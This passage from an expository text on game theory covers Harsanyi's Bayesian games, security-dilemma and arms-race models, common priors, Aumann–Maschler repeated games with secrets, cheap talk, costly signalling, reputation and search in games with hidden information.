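Holding back is better if 3 − 8p > 1 − p, which means p < 2/7, or about 29%. Player 2 in the High/Low game also acts on a probability, but the rules of that game make High and Low equally likely, while no rule fixes the share of hostile neighbours.

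### Harsanyi's construction

Even a peaceful B may not hold back, since it may be afraid of A. B's choice depends on what B thinks A wants, on what B thinks A thinks B wants, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of incomplete information. His example is two firms that compete on price. Neither knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other knows about its own.

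His solution replaces the regress with a lottery. The steps are these:

1. List the possible *types* of each player. A type includes everything private about the player, such as aims, resources and beliefs about the others.
2. Add a chance move at the start of the game that draws a type for every player. Each player sees only their own.
3. Assume that all the players know the probabilities in this lottery. This is the *common prior*.
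4. Let each player use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to work out how likely the other players' types are given their own.
5. Define a strategy as a plan that names an action for each type the player might have been.
6. Look for a *Bayesian equilibrium*, in which every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies.

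The game of incomplete information has now become one of imperfect information. The players all know the rules but, as in poker, have not seen part of a chance move.

For the two neighbours, suppose the lottery has 100 equally likely tickets.

| | B peaceful | B hostile |
|---|---|---|
| A peaceful | 60 | 15 |
| A hostile | 15 | 10 |

Suppose one of 100 equally likely tickets is drawn to determine whether A and B are each peaceful or hostile, and A sees only its own type. If A is peaceful, 75 tickets remain possible and B is hostile on 15 of them, so A puts the chance that B is hostile at 15/75, or 20%. If A is hostile, B is hostile on 10 of the 25 remaining tickets, so the chance is 40%. In this example, a side's own character is evidence about the other's, perhaps because the same history shaped both.

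In one Bayesian equilibrium, peaceful types hold back and hostile types strike. A peaceful player A gets 3 − 8 × 0.2 = 1.4 by holding back and 0.8 by striking. In another, everyone strikes, because holding back gives −5 when the opponent is certain to attack. Harsanyi's method finds both equilibria but does not determine which one the players will reach.

A peaceful A still needs a plan for being hostile, because B does not know A's type and has to allow for what a hostile A would do. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that the types could be treated as separate players, each with its own strategy, with a lottery picking which of them play. The lottery is a modelling device. Harsanyi described it as the situation seen by an outside observer who knows everything the players know in common but none of their private information.

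### Fear of fear

A peaceful A cares whether B will strike, and even a peaceful B may strike out of fear. Suppose 20% of possible Bs are hostile and always strike, while a peaceful B strikes with probability r. The chance of an attack is then 0.2 + 0.8r, which exceeds A's threshold for striking, 2/7, when r is above about 0.11. A peaceful B should reason the same way about A.

So far this only makes war possible, because peace remains an equilibrium. Fear has a much larger effect if some peaceful sides are easier to frighten than others. Suppose a peaceful side gets a payoff of −L if it is struck while holding back, and L differs between sides. Striking is then better once the chance of an attack exceeds 2/(2 + L). Each side knows its own L, and each could belong to any of the groups below.

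| Group | Share of possible types | Payoff if struck while holding back | Strikes if the chance of attack exceeds | Share in this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5% | – | Always strikes | 5% |
| Very exposed | 10% | −48 | 4% | 15% |
| Exposed | 15% | −18 | 10% | 30% |
| Sturdy | 70% | −5 | 29% | 100% |

The hostile types strike, so everyone faces at least a 5% chance of attack. The very exposed types find that risk too high, so they strike too, which raises the chance to 15%. At 15% the exposed types also strike, which raises it to 30%, and at 30% the sturdy types do too. The only equilibrium is war, although 95% of the possible types would prefer that nobody struck.

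A small change can stop the spread. If the exposed group made up 12% of the types instead of 15%, and the sturdy group 73%, the chance of attack would reach only 27%. The sturdy types could then hold back if they expected each other to do so.

### The security dilemma

International relations scholars call a similar problem the *security dilemma*. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to become more secure make other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else, but the navy Britain needed to protect its shipping also threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

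Jervis based part of his analysis on Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, the outcome each wants most. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. The hold-or-strike game between peaceful sides has the same structure. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, each player prefers to defect even when sure that the other will cooperate, so reassurance alone cannot help.

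According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, and vulnerable states feel this fear most. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain had the sea to protect it and could wait until an aggressor made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs. In the table above, Britain would count as sturdy and Austria as exposed.

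Jervis also thought that leaders make the dilemma worse by misunderstanding it. If they assume that everyone can see their arms are defensive, they take any objection as proof of hostility. He described the opposite mistake too. British leaders in the 1930s, who had learned from the First World War to worry about needless conflict, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A policy designed to reassure a frightened state can be disastrous against an aggressor.

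### How a small chance of hostility can make an arms race certain

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that the spiral can happen between fully rational players, even without misunderstanding. In its model, two sides choose at the same time whether to build new weapons.

| | Other side builds | Other side does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | μ − c |
| Do not build | −d | 0 |

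The loss from being the only side without the weapons is d, and the gain from being the only side with them is μ. Each side knows its own cost of building, c, but not its opponent's. This cost can be political and moral as well as financial, and it varies continuously between 0 and some maximum below d. The two sides' costs are independent, so a side learns nothing about its opponent's cost from its own.

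A side with c below μ builds whatever the other does, and this is the hostile type. All the others would most like neither side to build, but they would build if they were sure that the other side would. If the other side builds with probability q, building is the better choice when

c < (1 − q)μ + qd

Let F(c) be the probability that a side's cost is at most c. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* is that

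F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c

Suppose a side with cost c expects every type with a lower cost to build. It loses F(c)d on average if it does not build, and c if it does. Under the multiplier condition, the loss from building is never the larger of the two, so any positive μ makes building the better choice. Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race is then certain, however small μ is. If the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some types do not build.

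For example, suppose d is 10, μ is 0.1, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only 1 type in 80 is hostile. Those types build, which makes building worthwhile for every type with a cost below 0.22, or 2.8% of all types. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 4.7%, then 7.1%, then 10%, and every type builds by the fourteenth round after the hostile types.

A small chance of hostility does not always have this effect. Baliga and Sjöström identify several cases in which the spread stops:

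- Low-cost types are rare enough that a high-cost side is unlikely to meet one.
- Each side can predict the other's cost fairly precisely.
- Everyone knows one side's cost. In the example, if everyone knew that B's cost was above 0.22, B could safely hold back, and so could every A that was not hostile.
- There are only a few distinct types and hostile ones are very rare. In the earlier table, fear would not spread if fewer than 4% of types were hostile, because even the very exposed would hold back.

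An arms race therefore requires broad uncertainty about how reluctant each side is to arm, in addition to a few hostile types. Credible information about just one side's costs of arming could be enough to prevent the race.

### What talk can change

Baliga and Sjöström then let both sides send a message before they choose. The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that they are not binding and do not directly affect either side's payoff. They seem useless because every type wants the other side not to build and so has a reason to sound peaceful. An arrangement in which tough types say "Hawk" and gentle types say "Dove" fails to prevent the race.

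A less obvious arrangement works. The types with the lowest costs, including the hostile ones, say "Dove" and hope to arm alone. The types with high costs also say "Dove", but sincerely. Only the types in between say "Hawk". Neither side builds if both say "Hawk", and both build if their messages differ. After two "Doves", only the low-cost types build.

The types in between say "Hawk" because they most want to match the other side, and after a "Hawk" they know exactly what will happen. This also takes them out of the group that says "Dove", leaving a gap in that group's range of costs. The gap makes it harder for fear to spread, much as the smaller exposed group did in the earlier example.

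In the numerical example, this equilibrium leads to peace about 62% of the time. One side arms alone about 23.5% of the time, and both arm in the remaining 14.5%. Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of an arms race approaches zero as hostile types become rarer, but hostile types may have to be very rare before the chance gets close to zero. If μ is 0.001, so that only 1 type in 8,000 is hostile, both sides hold back about 95% of the time.

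Talk does not guarantee this result. There is always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and build. In another, peace prevails only about half the time when hostile types are rare. The high-cost types also have to accept that an opponent who falsely claims to be a "Dove" will sometimes exploit them. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. These cases illustrate the types in the model but do not test it.

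### When fear does not spread

Everything so far depends on a side becoming more willing to strike or arm when it expects the other to do so. If war were so destructive that simultaneous strikes gave each side −10 instead of 0, A would do better to hold back, however likely an attack was. A frightened side would then back down, which a hostile side could exploit, but fear would not spread. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a bargaining game in which aggression encourages aggression if conflict does little damage and striking first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more cautious.

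Supporters of deterrence object that weapons can prevent a war by making an attack too costly. The 2004 model cannot settle this dispute, as Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge, because it assumes that mutual distrust is the problem and ends once the weapons are built. A government would have to decide what sort of opponent it is likely to face before using the model.

### Does everyone start from the same probabilities?

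The common prior is the most disputed part of Harsanyi's method. Two card players can share a prior because they have both seen the deck, but two governments have nothing comparable to consult and may disagree about how common hostile governments are even when they have the same evidence. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that people have different preferences but are reluctant to accept that they have different prior probabilities.

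Assuming that both sides share a prior can change the conclusion. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is hostile, B thinks there is a 35% chance that A is hostile, and each knows the other's estimate. Even a peaceful B will strike, because 35% is above the threshold of 2/7. A expects this and strikes too. An analyst who gave both sides A's prior would wrongly conclude that peace was possible.

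A common prior also rules out some ordinary behaviour. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) gives the example of an asset worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks 1 is twice as likely as 2, so expects it to be worth 4/3. A buyer thinks the reverse and expects it to be worth 5/3. Both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2. If these opinions are common knowledge, they cannot come from a common prior, because the owner would take the buyer's willingness to buy as evidence that the asset was worth more, and the buyer would take the owner's willingness to sell as evidence that it was worth less.

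Defenders of common priors reply that rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so any differences in their probabilities must come from differences in information. The essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors* defends a version of this view and notes that many intellectuals are surprised by what it implies about disagreement. The view has some appeal as a claim about ideal reasoners, but it is weak as a description of governments.

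Lipman's own result is a better defence of the common prior. He proved that, in finite models, a common prior places almost no restriction on what people believe about each other's beliefs up to any fixed number of levels. The only condition is that nobody rules out what somebody else thinks possible. For the asset, he makes many equally likely copies of each value. The owner's information groups two copies of the low value with one of the high, so the owner thinks the low value has a two-thirds chance. The buyer's information groups two copies of the high value with one of the low, so the buyer gives the high value that chance. They now disagree because they have different information, even though they share a prior. The copies eventually run out, but with enough of them the first N levels of belief stay the same.

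The theory also works without a common prior. Harsanyi called games with a common prior "consistent" and those without one "inconsistent", and proved in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that a consistent game has essentially only one such prior. He noted that Selten's version, with a separate player for each type, works for inconsistent games too. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the frequent complaint that "anything can happen" once players have different priors. The hold-or-strike example supports this, since its different estimates lead to a single prediction. But the analyst needs to know both priors, which is harder than assuming a common one.

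### Beliefs about beliefs without end

Harsanyi avoided the regress by including a player's beliefs in the type. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that this approach need not leave out any possible chain of beliefs, although a short list of types might. A full description of what each player believes about the facts, about the others' beliefs, and so on without end determines a set of possible worlds, and the complete chain of beliefs can serve as the player's type.

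The remaining objection is that nobody reasons through this many levels, although the higher levels can affect the outcome. In Lipman's example, a sale that both sides know to be profitable is possible if this knowledge extends to a million levels, but impossible if it extends forever and the traders share a common prior. No human trader could tell these two cases apart. In the arms race example, the reasoning takes fourteen rounds to lead every type to build. If players stopped after three rounds and assumed that others did the same, only about 7% of types would build.

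Players may not need to reason at all, though. Suppose many pairs of states decide each year whether to build, and each state looks only at how many others built the year before. If only the hostile types build in the first year, the shares in the following years are 2.8%, 4.7%, 7.1% and 10%, just as in the chain of reasoning. Experience can lead players to the equilibrium without anyone reasoning through fourteen levels of fear. This argument is much weaker for a crisis that happens only once.

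### Aims nobody thought to list

Harsanyi's lottery can draw only the types included in it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each type by how well that type fits the evidence, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A player who has never imagined a certain aim will therefore attribute even clear signs of it to an aim they have considered.

Harsanyi allowed for doubt about which options an opponent has. He included every option that any player thinks conceivable and gave unavailable ones a payoff so low that the opponent would never use them. If a general does not know whether the enemy has a certain weapon, the game can include both a type of enemy that can use it and a type for which using it would be ruinous, provided somebody has thought of the weapon.

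One reply is to add a type called "something else". A needs to know how likely B is to strike, but doesn't need to know why. If A puts known kinds of hostility at 20% and unknown kinds at 5%, the total is 25% and A should still hold back. If A puts unknown kinds at 10% instead, the total is 30% and A should strike. Past surprises may give A a rough estimate for the unknown kinds.

A can use this method without knowing B's motive, but it works only if A's list includes every action B can take. It does not help A decide what to offer B, since A cannot know what would satisfy an aim it has not imagined.

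## How actions and messages give secrets away

The two neighbours in the hold-or-strike game choose only once, so neither can learn by watching the other. Most rivals deal with each other repeatedly, so each can learn about the other from its actions. A side that acts on a secret may gain now, but it also reveals information that the other side can use later.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the theory of this trade-off in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *An interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2006) traces the work to a study of the Geneva disarmament talks with the Soviet Union by Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm whose team included Harsanyi and Selten. Aumann and Maschler noticed that the talks were repeated and that neither side knew how many weapons the other held. An American proposal in one round might show the Soviet negotiators what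 the United States had, which would affect later rounds. Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote their reports between 1966 and 1968, but game theorists had to pass around bootleg copies until the reports came out as a book in 1995.

### Three games with a secret

In the basic model there are two payoff tables, A and B. A fair coin decides which one is in force, and only player 1 learns the result. The players then use that table in every round. Player 1 picks a row while player 2 picks a column, and player 2 owes player 1 the amount in the cell. Both then see the row and the column, but player 2 does not see the amounts, because they could reveal the table. Each player cares about the average amount per round over a very long run. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) compares this to traders who bargain over an asset and find out only at the end what it was worth.

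*Game 1.*

| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The obvious way for player 1 to use the secret is to play Top under A and Bottom under B, but this choice of row reveals to player 2 which table is in force. Player 1 earns an average of 1/2 in the first round, whichever column player 2 picks. If player 2 saw Top in that round, they play Right in every later round, and if they saw Bottom, they play Left. Player 1 never earns anything again.

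Player 1 can instead ignore the secret and toss a coin each round to choose the row. This earns an average of 1/4 per round, however long the game lasts. The two plans have the same average total after two rounds, and ignoring the secret gives a higher total from the third round on.

If player 1 knows which round is the last, a better plan is to ignore the secret until then and use it once. Over 10 rounds this earns 9/4 + 1/2 in total, or 0.275 per round. Over 1,000 rounds it earns 0.25025 per round, barely more than the 0.25 player 1 would earn by never using the secret.

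*Game 2* replaces each 1 in Game 1 with −1. Player 1 now plays Bottom under A and Top under B. This immediately reveals the table to player 2, who cannot gain from knowing it because the chosen row contains only zeros. The value is 0, since no cell gives player 1 more than 0. If player 1 ignored the secret, they would lose 1/4 per round.

*Game 3.*

| | A: Left | A: Middle | A: Right | B: Left | B: Middle | B: Right |
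|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 reveals which table applies, player 2 picks Middle under A or Left under B, and player 1 gets 0. If player 1 ignores the secret, player 2 picks Right, where the 2s and −2s cancel out, so player 1 again gets 0.

Player 1 can earn 1 by revealing part of the secret. Before the first round, player 1 picks a row at random and then plays it in every round. Under A, player 1 picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. Under B, these probabilities are reversed.

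Suppose the players play eight typical games, four with each table. Player 1 plays Top in three of the A games and one of the B games, so a player 2 who sees Top should put the probability of A at 3/4. The average payments against Top are then

- Left: 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3
- Middle: 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 = 1
- Right: 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1

Player 2 cannot pay less than 1, and the same holds after Bottom with Left and Middle swapped. Right is safe only if player 2 has no idea which table is in force, and Middle is safe only if player 2 is sure that it is A. When player 2 assigns a probability of 3/4 to A, neither choice is safe.

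The section titles of *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament* (Aumann, 2025, a reprint of the 1966 report) correspond to three possible results: a player cannot benefit from information in the long run, should disclose it, or should disclose part of it.

### The smallest concave function

One rule covers all three games. Let p be the probability that player 2 gives to table A, and let u(p) be the value of the game if player 1 ignores the secret. Player 1 then in effect plays the average of the two tables, weighted by p and 1 − p. This gives

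- Game 1: u(p) = p(1 − p)
- Game 2: u(p) = −p(1 − p)
- Game 3: u(p) = the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|

A lottery such as the one in Game 3 replaces the belief p with one of several new beliefs p_s, each with some probability λ_s. The new beliefs must average out to the old one, because player 2 knows how lotteries work and player 1 cannot push the belief in one direction on average. Any split that meets this condition is possible. To produce it, player 1 sends signal s under table A with probability λ_s p_s / p, which in Game 3 is (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4. If player 1 reveals nothing more after that, the result is u(p_s). The best that player 1 can do this way is

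cav u(p) = max Σ_s λ_s u(p_s), where Σ_s λ_s = 1, Σ_s λ_s p_s = p and every λ_s ≥ 0

The function cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points, so you can picture cav u as a string pulled tight over the graph of u. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the infinitely repeated game equals cav u(p).

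In Game 1 the graph of u is a hill. The string follows it, so player 1 gains nothing by revealing information. In Game 2 the graph is a valley, and the string runs straight across at height 0 from p = 0 to p = 1. These endpoints correspond to full disclosure. In Game 3, u is 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and it has peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and 3/4. The string runs from peak to peak above the dip at p = 1/2.

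Renault's proof that player 1 can do no better relies on a limit to how much player 2's belief can move. The belief must stay between 0 and 1, and its expected change is always zero, so it eventually almost stops moving. From then on, player 1's choice of row hardly depends on the table, and player 1 earns little more than u at the belief player 2 has reached. Averaged over the possible final beliefs, this payoff is at most cav u(p).

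The same argument shows how much a secret can be worth in a game of T rounds. The value lies between cav u(p) and

cav u(p) + M Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √T

where M is the largest entry in the tables, ignoring signs, and p_k is the probability of table k. For Game 1 at even odds the upper limit is 1/4 + 1/√T, which is 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000.

Player 2 can work out these beliefs only by knowing player 1's strategy, which opponents rarely reveal. David Blackwell's work on games with several payoffs at once gives player 2 a defence that doesn't need this knowledge. In Game 1, player 2 tracks what its average loss so far would be under A and what it would be under B. If only the A average is above 1/4, player 2 plays Right, which loses nothing under A. If only the B average is above 1/4, player 2 plays Left. If both are, player 2 mixes the two, giving more weight to the column that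 protects against the larger excess. In the long run neither average stays above 1/4, whatever player 1 does.

In his interview with Hart, Aumann sums up the theory by saying that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it". He adds that a player can use information only as far as they are willing to reveal it.

### What the theorem needs

Several of the theorem's assumptions often fail in practice.

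- *Player 2 sees the moves.* If player 2 in Game 1 never saw the rows, player 1 could use the secret every round and earn 1/2 for ever. Aumann and Maschler extended the theorem to games in which the players see only part of what happens. As Sorin explains, not using a secret and not revealing it are then different things, and it is not revealing it that matters for the theorem.
- *The secret stays the same.* If a new coin toss chose the table each round, player 1 could again earn 1/2 for ever, because yesterday's secret would be no help to player 2 today. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) describes games between these extremes, in which the table changes now and then. Renault proved that they too have a value, with a formula close to Aumann and Maschler's.
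- *There are finitely many possible secrets.* *Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states* (2012) finds anomalies in long games when there are infinitely many.
- *Players care about the long-run average.* Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied other payoffs that depend only on how play goes in the long run. The informed side can still guarantee cav u, but the uninformed side cannot always hold it to that, so the game may have no value.

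A game can also lack a value when both sides have secrets, as they did in Geneva. Renault gives an example from Mertens and Zamir with four payoff tables, in which each player privately learns one of two equally likely facts. The game has no value because player 1 can guarantee at most −1/4 per round, while the lowest payoff player 2 can be sure of holding player 1 to is 0.

Sorin's account of the proof shows why an endless game may have no value. Whatever plan player 1 has for releasing information, player 2 can wait until that plan has revealed nearly all it ever will before using their own secret. Player 1 can do the same, so each would like to outwait the other, and an endless game has no last round to stop them. If the number of rounds is fixed, the game has a value by the minimax theorem, and Mertens and Zamir proved that these values approach a limit as the game gets longer. But no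 pair of plans works well in all long games at once, so the theory is less help to two negotiators who do not know how long their talks will last.

The theorem also assumes that the players' interests are directly opposed. If their interests partly coincide, player 1 may want player 2 to know the secret, but then has to convince player 2 that it is true. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found games in which cooperation would help both players but cannot happen in equilibrium, because player 2 has no reason to trust player 1. An arrangement can work only if no type of player 1 wants to imitate another. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* shows that when the players are patient, arrangements that reveal information in only finitely many rounds can approximate every equilibrium result.

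### Why talk carries less as interests diverge

The simplest way to share a secret is to say it. Cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind the speaker or directly affect anyone's payoff, can only work if the speaker has a reason to be truthful. In a zero-sum game the speaker has no such reason, because any message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker. If their interests coincide completely, the speaker can tell the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between, where interests only partly coincide.

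An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model uses the example of a president and an adviser. The adviser knows the right size for a budget, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The president wants to spend the right amount, but the adviser wants to spend 10 more, and the president knows this. Each dislikes a budget more the further it is from the amount they want.

Suppose an adviser knows the right budget, which is between 0 and 100, but wants the president to spend 10 more than that. Exact figures are useless in this case. If the president believed them, an adviser who knew the right amount was 40 would say 50. If the president then subtracted 10 from every figure, the adviser would say 60, and so on. A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the adviser says "low" if the right amount is below 30 and "high" if it is above, and the president spends the midpoint of that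 range, 15 or 65. If the right amount is 25, the adviser wants 35, which is closer to 15, and so says "low". If it is 35, the adviser wants 45, which is closer to 65, and so says "high". If it is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from both budgets, so either message is equally good.

Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium has this form under standard assumptions. The speaker in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. There is a largest possible number of intervals, and every smaller number is possible too. In the budget example, with the adviser's bias b written as a fraction of the whole scale, N intervals are possible if

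2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Adviser wants to overspend by | Most intervals the adviser can report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1 |

If there is only one interval, the adviser conveys no useful information. Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it, so low reports are more precise than high ones. This is because an adviser who wants a big budget has less reason to lie when calling for a small one.

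The theorem was correct, but its proof had gaps, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a corrigendum. The theorem's assumptions matter more than those gaps. It assumes that the president knows which way the adviser leans and by how much, and a president who did not know would have to guess at that too. There is also always an equilibrium in which the president ignores the adviser and the adviser talks at random, as in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, and nothing in the theory rules it out. However, experiments suggest that many people dislike lying even when it has no penalty, so real talk may convey somewhat more information than the model allows. Talk about resolve is a hard case because nearly every state would like to seem determined, and the section on war returns to it. Evidence that the listener can check works differently from such talk, and the section on advanced AI systems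 discusses it.

### Signals that cost something

A *signal* is any action or message from which others draw conclusions about what is hidden. If a claim is so easy to make that others don't believe it, a player can sometimes support it by doing something that would not be worth doing if the claim were false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applied this idea to education.

Suppose that over the length of a contract an able worker is worth $100,000 to an employer and a less able one $60,000, and employers cannot tell them apart. A year of study costs an able worker $10,000 in money and effort, and a less able one $20,000. To keep the example simple, assume that study teaches nothing useful. Employers pay $100,000 to anyone who has studied for y years and $60,000 to everyone else. The two types separate if

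- able workers find study worthwhile: 100,000 − 10,000y > 60,000, so y < 4
- less able workers do not: 100,000 − 20,000y < 60,000, so y > 2

Any requirement between two and four years therefore separates the two types. The pay rise must be worth more than the required study costs the able type and less than it costs the other type. If a year of study cost both types the same, no requirement would separate them, however high the cost.

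Signalling can leave everybody worse off. With a three-year requirement, able workers end up with $70,000 after the cost of studying and the others with $60,000. If half the workers were able and nobody studied, employers could pay everyone the average, $80,000. But an able worker who refused to study would get only $60,000, because employers would assume they were less able.

The theory does not determine which requirement employers will settle on, or whether they will settle on one at all. If employers draw no conclusions from education, nobody studies, which is also an equilibrium. Spence's later survey lists the choice of equilibrium concept, and whether equilibria exist, among the open areas of research on signalling. The result also depends on employers having no other information about ability. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) presents a model in which some employers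 can partly judge ability for themselves. Some able workers then skip the education and work for the better-informed firms. Similarly, expensive displays are less necessary when a rival has good spies.

### Reputation

Separation requires the strong type to do something the weak type would not copy. When a player will face many opponents, copying can become very profitable. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson in one paper, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in another, showed how a small doubt about a player's type can support a reputation.

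Suppose a chain of shops operates in 20 towns and faces a different possible rival in each. The rivals decide one after another whether to enter, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or fight a price war.

| | Payoff to the rival | Payoff to a weak chain |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain yields | 1/2 | 0 |
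| Rival enters, chain fights | −1/2 | −1 |

If everyone knows that the chain is weak, backward induction solves the game, as in the centipede game. The chain yields in the last town, where it has no later rivals to deter, and therefore in every earlier town too. All 20 rivals enter and the chain earns nothing. Selten called this the chain-store paradox because he found it hard to believe that a real chain would behave this way.

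Now suppose the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it always fights. A rival stays out if the chance of a fight is at least 1/2. In the last town, only a tough chain fights, so the last rival stays out if the probability p of a tough chain has reached 1/2.

In the town before that, a weak chain has a reason to fight, because a fight may convince the last rival that it is tough. When p is small, it cannot always fight, because if it did, a fight would leave p unchanged. In equilibrium it fights just often enough for a fight to raise p to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then 2p. The rival stays out if 2p is at least 1/2, so p must be at least 1/4. By the same reasoning, the threshold halves with each earlier town, to 1/8, 1/16 and so on.

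With seven towns to go, the threshold is 1/128, which is below 1%, so the first 14 rivals all stay out. They expect even a weak chain to fight while it has so much future business to protect. A weak chain therefore earns 28 from those 14 towns without fighting a price war, and averages nothing from the last six, where rivals start to test it.

In Game 1, player 1 had to give up using a secret in order to keep it. The weak chain, by contrast, keeps its secret by acting like a tough one, and it benefits from the pretence itself. In both cases, an action reveals nothing as long as every type would take it.

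The model assumes that later rivals see every fight, that each cares only about its own town, and that they think a tough chain is possible. The outcome depends heavily on which type they have in mind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes a result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players who know when the game will end should defect in every round, but a little uncertainty about payoffs is enough for them to cooperate until shortly before the end. A small doubt leads to cooperation in that game, whereas the chain uses one to threaten a fight. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that an analyst who may choose the unlikely type freely can justify almost any pattern of play in a long game. The reliability of a prediction based on reputation therefore depends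 on the evidence about which types the opponents actually consider.

Kreps and Wilson also examined a chain that faces the same rival every time, when the rival may be tough too. A weak chain then has reason to keep fighting in the hope that the rival is weak and will give up, and a weak rival has the same reason to stay. So two weak players can fight a long price war, although each would have yielded at once if it had known that the other never would.

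## Finding good moves in chess and in games with hidden pieces

The games so far have been small enough to solve on paper. In chess, poker or Stratego, a player or a computer can examine only a tiny part of the game tree before choosing a move. If nothing is hidden, a program can search the part of the tree that follows from the current position and ignore the rest, but this shortcut fails in games with hidden information.

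### How a chess program searches

In *minimax search*, a chess program applies backward induction to a tree of the next few moves. The tree stops before the game ends, so an *evaluation function* estimates how good each of the last positions is, for example by counting the pieces, and the program uses these estimates in place of payoffs. Alan Turing and David Champernowne used minimax search in 1948 for a chess program called Turochamp, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026). Modern programs have far better evaluation functions, look further ahead and skip branches that cannot affect the result.

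The method works because the value of a chess position hardly depends on how the position arose. The few exceptions, such as whether a king has already moved, can be recorded with the position. A grandmaster could take over a stranger's game at move 30 and play it as well as if she had played it from the start. Likewise, a program can solve just the rest of the game and ignore branches that can no longer be reached.

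Taking over a stranger's poker hand is harder than taking over a stranger's chess game. In the High/Low game, whether player 2 should call a bet depends on how often player 1 bets with a Low card. Player 2 can't see this from the table, because it depends on what player 1 would do with a card they may not be holding.

### The coin game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) isolates the problem in a very small game. Only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, gaining 0.50 if it landed heads and losing 0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 keeps the coin, player 2 guesses how it landed, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses.

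Player 2 would be mistaken to guess heads half the time, even though the guessing part on its own looks like matching pennies, because player 1 compares the value of keeping each coin with its sale price. If player 2 guesses heads with probability q, keeping a heads coin is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q to player 1, and keeping a tails coin is worth 2q − 1.

| Player 2 guesses heads | Player 1's best choice with heads | Player 1's best choice with tails | Player 1's average |
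|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Keep, for 1 | Sell, for −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25% of the time | Either, for 0.50 | Either, for −0.50 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | Sell, for 0.50 | Keep, for 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% of the time | Sell, for 0.50 | Keep, for 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always | Sell, for 0.50 | Keep, for 1 | 0.75 |

Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. Nothing can hold player 1 below 0, because selling every coin averages 0.

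If the sale prices are swapped, so that tails sells for 0.50 and heads costs 0.50 to get rid of, then by the same calculation player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The guessing part still has the same moves and payoffs, and player 2 knows just as little about the coin. Player 1 can no longer sell by the time player 2 guesses, but the prices still matter because they affect which coins player 1 chooses to keep. Analyzing the guessing part alone therefore cannot give the right answer.

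### Improving one part of a plan

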